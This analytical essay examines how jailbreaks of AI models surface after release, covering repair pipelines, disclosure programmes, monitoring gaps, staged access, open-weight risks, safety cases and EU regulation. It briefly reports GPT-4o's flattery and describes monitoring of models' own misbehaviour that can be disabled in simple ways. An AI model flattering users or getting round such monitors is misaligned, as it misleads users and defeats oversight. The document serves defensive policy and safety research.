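A company can also discover a failure too late to prevent the harm. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days and complained, but someone who gets useful help with a pathogen has reason to keep quiet, and the company may find out only after an attack. Gradual release therefore works best for failures that are easy to notice and undo.

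The lessons may not apply to the next model either. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models and other training methods as useful but not definitive. Sometimes testers can't establish how much more capable a new model is. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged, mostly from past trends, that Mythos 5 was about as large an advance as expected. Without knowing its model's limits, a company can't be sure that the first failure will be small enough to learn from.

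*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues that quick repair is a good defence when an attacker has to use a jailbroken model for a long time, but an inadequate one when a single answer can cause great harm. Both cases can occur within the same subject. A beginner who needs months of help with laboratory problems gives the company many chances to notice, while a trained biologist who lacks one piece of information may need only one conversation.

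Developers also have less time to respond to a jailbreak when the model is more capable. OpenAI believes that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. An attacker who gained that ability through a jailbreak for a single day could break into systems before OpenAI fixed the problem.

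### From a report to a repair

When a company learns of a jailbreak, it can repair its safeguards in five steps:

1. Staff reproduce the jailbreak to find out how often it works and on which subjects.
2. A language model writes many variants that apply the same technique to other harmful requests.
3. Engineers retrain a classifier on the original jailbreak, the variants and a collection of harmless messages.
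4. They run the new classifier on ordinary conversations and adjust it if it blocks too many of them.
5. They add it to the product and watch for altered versions of the attack.

Peng and colleagues measured how well the middle steps work. They used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each protected by a classifier that screened incoming prompts. They assumed the company had seen only one successful example of each strategy, and they used another model to write 1,000 imitations of each example. Retraining the classifier on these imitations reduced the success rate of new attacks with the same strategies by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of attacks with altered versions of the strategies, which the classifier had not been trained on, by 93.6%.

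Retraining on the original examples alone left the attacks with an average success rate of 12% across both groups. Adding the imitations lowered it to about 1.3%. A method that needed fewer resources, in which a model wrote text-matching rules to filter out the attacks, also worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the altered ones.

The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless WildChat messages than before. The test probably understates the increase, because Peng and colleagues had also trained the classifier on WildChat messages, and inappropriate content had already been removed from their collection. The test therefore contained few of the borderline requests that are hardest to classify. When Anthropic repaired Fable 5, the extra false alarms affected programmers doing routine debugging.

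The experiment also did not include attackers who respond to the repair. The researchers chose the altered strategies themselves and acknowledge that someone who understood the method might design attacks to exploit it. They also assumed that the company could recognize successful jailbreaks afterwards, which is often the hard part.

The repairs to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 blocked almost all attempts to use the jailbreaks they targeted. But AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, so blocking a known one doesn't necessarily make the next one harder to find.

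Little is known about how long repairs take. Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a repair needs, but not how much time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the public can't see how quickly companies respond, and they want someone to publish each model's time to fix. In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update less than a week after its rollout began, and Anthropic returned a repaired Fable 5 to public use 19 days after withdrawing it. OpenAI could restore an older version without repairing anything first. Both cases were emergencies, and a report from an unknown researcher may wait much longer.

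### Getting a report to the developer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Researchers could report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons only through the two companies' bounty programmes, which come with secrecy agreements. Neither company's agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Since many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, one company could repair its product while the others remained exposed.

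Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google says this is because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button that sent no acknowledgement and a legal form with no commitment to act. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked.

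They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this for known techniques. Google has a better case if it means the general weakness that lets people keep inventing new techniques. But even a company that expects repairs to take years could use the reports to monitor its traffic for the reported technique in the meantime.

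SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Good contacts at AI companies help only partly. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In his experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid acknowledging reports, because a written record of a known danger could later help prove negligence.

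Anthropic has been more open about cyber jailbreaks since the government's intervention over Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and it has no equivalent programme for biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. A company could reasonably want tighter secrecy for biology, where a leaked jailbreak might do lasting damage, but that hardly justifies silence about jailbreaks it has already fixed.

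Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to eventually receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and set a limited period of secrecy. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the centre's process. It still depends on developers choosing to respond.

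### What monitoring can miss

If nobody reports a jailbreak, the company has to notice it in the traffic, and sometimes it does. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. The number of attempts it missed is unknown.

Safeguards can also be missing without the public knowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did not run its bioweapon classifiers on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are presumably much less likely than strangers to want a biological weapon, so the gap may have done no harm. But it lasted eleven months, far longer than a company would need to retrain a classifier.

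The most detailed public criticism of Anthropic's monitoring concerns misbehaviour by the models themselves. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from such misbehaviour as low. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog, an automated system filters out false alarms and passes about 50 records a week to human reviewers. The monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and can be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses out of the report's public version to keep them out of search engines and future training data.

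METR's reviewers could read the internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one. Based on those examples, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

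The review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and no conclusions changed. The doubts are also only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because much of the monitoring covers Anthropic's internal use of its models. Still, a company that has trouble monitoring its own agents may find it at least as hard to monitor millions of customers, some of whom are trying to hide what they are doing. Anthropic calls catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from internal use, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", whereas it considers most of the internal threats "likely" to be mitigated.

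Outsiders can't easily settle such questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can judge it. However, a full list of gaps in monitoring would also help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

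### Restricting access

A developer can also limit who takes part in the search by offering a model first to its own staff, then to vetted customers, and only later to everyone. Vetting keeps out some attackers and makes the rest easier to identify. Anthropic used a version of this in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 to the public but limited access to the less protected Mythos 5. An attacker who wants to use Mythos 5 needs an approved account more than a jailbreak, so much of the protection depends on how well Anthropic chooses its customers and how well they protect their accounts.

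Restricting access also reduces the number of well-meaning people who search. In the example with 990 well-meaning searchers and 10 attackers, if vetting excludes 90% of the well-meaning searchers and 99% of the attackers, the chance that an attacker finds the jailbreak first drops from 1% to about 0.1%, but the first discovery takes ten times as long on average. If all 10 attackers got in with stolen accounts, they would compete with only 99 well-meaning searchers, and the chance that one of them finds it first would rise to about 9%.

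A vetted group also has narrower interests than the general public. Security engineers who use a model to look for software flaws are unlikely to ask for the kind of personal advice that exposed GPT-4o's flattery, so some failures will stay hidden until the company opens the model to a wider range of users.

Releasing a model in stages reduces this problem without removing it. In the earlier example of the K/t law with K equal to 5, each tenfold increase in total search reveals 11 or 12 new failures, so three such stages would reveal about 35. A single full release would eventually reveal the same 35, but staging lets the company repair about two thirds of them before the final expansion, while far fewer people have access. This benefit depends on the company waiting long enough at each stage to find and fix the failures.

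### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up nearly all of these tools, because it can't monitor or recall the copies. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep and share it. Restricting access no longer works either, because a single copy is enough to supply everyone else.

Users can also retrain the model. OpenAI says that a company considering such a release should allow for a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could modify the model, including fine-tuning. Testers therefore have to examine retrained versions as well as the original. Someone who has removed the model's refusals by retraining it does not need a jailbreak, so a long and unsuccessful search for jailbreaks would be weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

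Suppose a flaw leads to one serious misuse every 100 days on average. If the company hosts the model and blocks the flaw after 20 days, there is about an 18% chance that at least one misuse happens first. If the model is open-weight and people use it for three years, the flaw will lead to about 11 serious misuses on average.

Open release lets many more well-meaning researchers study a model closely, including its internal workings. The developer can use what they publish to make its next model safer, but the copies that people have already downloaded stay as they are.

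## How much weight pre-release findings keep

According to the asymmetry argument, findings made before release overstate how safe a model is afterwards. How much they overstate it depends on what the testers found. A finding of danger keeps its full weight. If a red teamer got a model to carry out a cyberattack, that result stands even if a million users later try and fail to do the same. The company may fix the jailbreak, or other tools may become just as capable, but the testers were still right about the model they tested.

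Findings of safety are different, because they depend partly on what testers looked for and didn't find. The table compares five common ones.

| Finding | What later search does to it | How quickly it goes stale | What would restore trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers found no universal jailbreak in N hours | The record stays true but matters less as users search more | Within days or months, or at once if a new technique appears | A new search of the current safeguards with the latest techniques |
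| Experts needed N hours to find one | One published jailbreak can cut the next attacker's effort to minutes | As soon as a working jailbreak spreads | New timed searches after each repair, and checks for jailbreaks in circulation |
| The model lacks dangerous capability X | Better elicitation can overturn it | In jumps, when somebody finds a better method | The same test, repeated with the best current methods |
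| The model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in N conversations | Ordinary use provides a larger sample, which confirms or corrects the rate | Slowly, unless the users, tools or model change | The rate measured in real conversations |
| Safeguards and monitoring together keep the risk low | A jailbreak may defeat one layer while others hold | As quickly as the layer it most depends on | Detection rates and repair times that outsiders have checked |

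### Claims about jailbreaks

Suppose experts search for 5,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that finding one takes at least about 1,670 expert hours on average. If experts are 100 times as efficient as ordinary users, the 12,000 weekly searchers in the earlier illustration would need about 14 weeks to do the equivalent of 1,670 expert hours. If experts are only ten times as efficient, users would need about ten days. A user could also find a jailbreak much sooner by luck, or by inventing a technique the experts never tried.

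The time experts needed to find a jailbreak is less informative than it looks, even before anyone publishes a jailbreak. AISI took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5. If jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average search time, based on that one search, is 1.6 to 237 hours. Ten separate searches averaging six hours would narrow the interval to 3.5 to 12.5 hours. Several small teams working independently would therefore give a much better estimate than one team that stops at its first success.

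### Claims about capability and frequency

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability keeps more weight if the model fell far short of the threshold. Further testing by the developer alone can change a close judgment. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. On September 1, 2026, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it did.

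A pre-release finding about an open-weight model has to allow for every elicitation method that people will invent while they still use copies of the model, because the developer can't add safeguards to those copies later.

Claims about how often a model misbehaves by accident can become more reliable after release. By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. A popular chatbot handles far more than that in a day, so the developer can soon check the pre-release estimate against a random sample of real use. The rate may then hold steady for months, although the number of failures grows with the number of conversations. The developer needs to check the rate again after changing the model or giving it new tools, or when people start using it for something else.

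### Claims about the whole system

A claim that the overall risk is low can still hold after a jailbreak is found if it did not depend on any one safeguard. Suppose classifiers stop 99% of dangerous requests, and monitoring catches 90% of the rest before anyone can use the answers. One dangerous request in 1,000 then succeeds. If a jailbreak defeats the classifiers but monitoring still works, one in ten succeeds, so the risk from people who have the jailbreak is 100 times as high.

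The developer could measure the second layer by having red teamers send disguised requests from ordinary accounts and counting how many the monitoring catches. It would also need to measure how long its repairs take. Readers of a system card can't check these figures, but outsiders working inside the company might be able to. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company.

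### A safety case that allows for later search

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help beginners cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Their method turns red teamers' effort into an estimate of attackers' time, and then into an estimate of risk:

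1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Red teamers try to get answers in any order they like. The developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled as time passes, and grades the answers against those of an unprotected model.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban the red teamers, because that would interrupt their search, but a separate team measures how hard it is to get a new account.
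4. Experts estimate how long a beginner would need to cause the harm with no AI and with an unprotected model, and how long beginners are willing to keep trying.
5. The developer adds the time needed to get past the safeguards and calculates how much less often attackers would succeed.

Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the average damage from a successful one, *p(t)* the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f(t)* the distribution of how long attackers persist. Then:

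annual risk = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model needs *r/Q* days to make *r* requests. Getting past the safeguards takes another *E(r)* days. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later:

p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without them

The model's uplift is the annual risk with the protected model minus the annual risk with no model at all.

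In an invented example, 20 people a year make an attempt, and anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success. The work takes 30 days with an unprotected model, and 40% of people persist that long. Safeguards add 60 days, and only 10% persist for the full 90. With no AI, the work takes 180 days, and 2% persist. The expected number of successes a year is 0.4 with the unprotected model, 0.1 with the protected one and 0.02 with no AI. Compared with no AI, the protected model adds 0.08 successes a year, or one every 12 or 13 years, and the unprotected model adds 0.38, or one every two or three years.

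The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold chosen in advance. Red teamers then keep searching for jailbreaks for as long as the assistant is in use. They also look for them online and have money to buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because beginners still had much work to do after getting the jailbreak, so a developer that responded within a month would be in time. The researchers note that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days.

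### The assumption most exposed to a crowd

The safety case assumes that each attempt is independent and individual red teamers are on average more skilled than individual attackers. Both assumptions can make the estimate look cautious even though it leaves out the effect of sharing. Suppose a red teamer needs 100 hours to find a jailbreak, a beginner needs 10,000, and the estimate uses 100 hours for every attacker. If 12,000 beginners each search for an hour a week, one of them will find a jailbreak after about six days on average. If that person posts it, everybody else needs only a few minutes.

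In the invented example, a public jailbreak that removed the 60-day delay would raise the number of added successes from 0.08 to 0.38 a year. It could raise the number further by encouraging more people to try, but the simulation does not include this effect.

Clymer and colleagues recognize that a much larger group can search for jailbreaks after release and share what it finds. Their continuing red teaming is meant to deal with this, since a jailbreak that red teamers can find online immediately lowers the estimate of how much time attackers need. It works less well for jailbreaks that attackers share privately. If the developer learned of one after two months and took another month to respond, the three months in the simulation would be used up.

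The example also covers only beginners with less than $30,000, so it can't rule out danger from trained biologists, who may need much less help. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Its main advantage over a single pre-release result is that the developer can update the calculation when a new jailbreak appears, and has already decided what to do if the total gets too high.

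### When the rules require new tests

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies whose models could cause serious, large-scale harm. Companies can meet them by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code requires a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests afterwards. Each company sets the trigger points for the lighter tests and may base them on time, training computation, the number of users or the tools a model can use.

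A company also has to explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has good reason to think something has seriously undermined the explanation. Examples include better testing methods, more computation for the model to use, and serious incidents or near misses. Incidents with similar models also count, which is sensible because jailbreaks often work on more than one model.

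Even without such an event, a company must update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to test every three months in their first frameworks, so timely updates depend heavily on the other triggers. The code doesn't specify how severe a jailbreak has to be to require an update, and it gives companies a "reasonable amount of time" to finish one.

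The code of practice does more to help outsiders keep searching. Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are much more open than the secrecy agreements in OpenAI's biological bounties, but they cover only evaluators the company has accepted.

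Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, warns in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that regulators still have limited information about how companies respond to new findings about biological risks. This makes it hard to tell whether safeguards remain effective after release.

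Developers' own rules are looser. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July says the company expects to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons strong, but "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". The policy's third edition introduced a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls that edition "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

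As part of its plans for models that could automate AI research, Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Achieving this would be useful and measurable, although bounty participants are only a small part of the public.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. These guidelines cover risks during training, so they don't settle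 how long a finding about a released model's safeguards stays valid.

### What a regulator should do about a new jailbreak

After one report of a jailbreak, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic pointed out afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. How a regulator should respond depends on what pre-release testing is meant to establish.

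Under the EU code, a company may release a model only after testing it and judging its risks acceptable. On this view, a regulator would ask whether a new jailbreak violates a condition of that judgment. If it does, the company would have to restrict or withdraw the model until it passes a new assessment. If Fable 5's release had depended only on testers finding no universal jailbreak, Amazon's narrow one would not have justified suspending it. But if nobody has written the conditions down, officials have to decide afterwards what the original approval meant.

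Majumdar and colleagues' view that red teaming can't anticipate every problem implies that testing gives only a lower bound on a model's danger. Anthropic likewise says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A regulator who agreed would assume before launch that somebody will find a universal jailbreak, and ask how much harm it could do before the company responded. A jailbreak found later would justify suspension only if it revealed more danger than the regulator had allowed for. In Fable 5's case, officials would have tested whether Amazon's method could find flaws that weaker models miss, and could have limited the model to vetted customers in the meantime.

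OpenAI comes closest to treating release as the real test, since its policy of gradual release relies on learning from use, but it also tests extensively beforehand. A regulator that took this approach would expect failures after launch. It would require companies to report them, set deadlines for repairs, and suspend a model only if the company couldn't fix the problem or people were already using it to cause serious harm. By this standard, Amazon's report showed the system working, because a well-meaning searcher found a weakness and told the developer within days. But waiting for evidence of harm would be reckless if the first misuse could kill thousands of people.

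The evidence on jailbreaks best supports treating the number found in testing as a lower bound, because AISI kept finding new ones in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI fixed the old ones. Using tests to decide whether to release a model makes more sense for dangerous capabilities, which developers can measure with the safeguards off. Releasing the model is a reasonable way to find common faults that do little lasting damage, as long as the company starts with a small group of users and watches closely.

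Suspending a model whenever somebody reports a jailbreak would be a mistake. People claim to have jailbroken almost every major model within days of its release, so few models would stay available. Researchers might also hesitate to report a minor weakness if doing so could cut off millions of users, and a company's rivals would have a reason to exaggerate one.

The EU code's list of conditions offers a better starting point. Before launch, a company and its regulator could agree on a response to each kind of discovery. A narrow jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools might require only a fix, while a universal jailbreak that unlocks the abilities the safeguards were meant to block might require the company to restrict access within hours. The regulator would still need its own testers to decide whether a jailbreak was narrow or universal, since the company would have a strong interest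 in calling it narrow. For an open-weight model, the regulator would have to make this decision before release, because nobody can restrict access afterwards.
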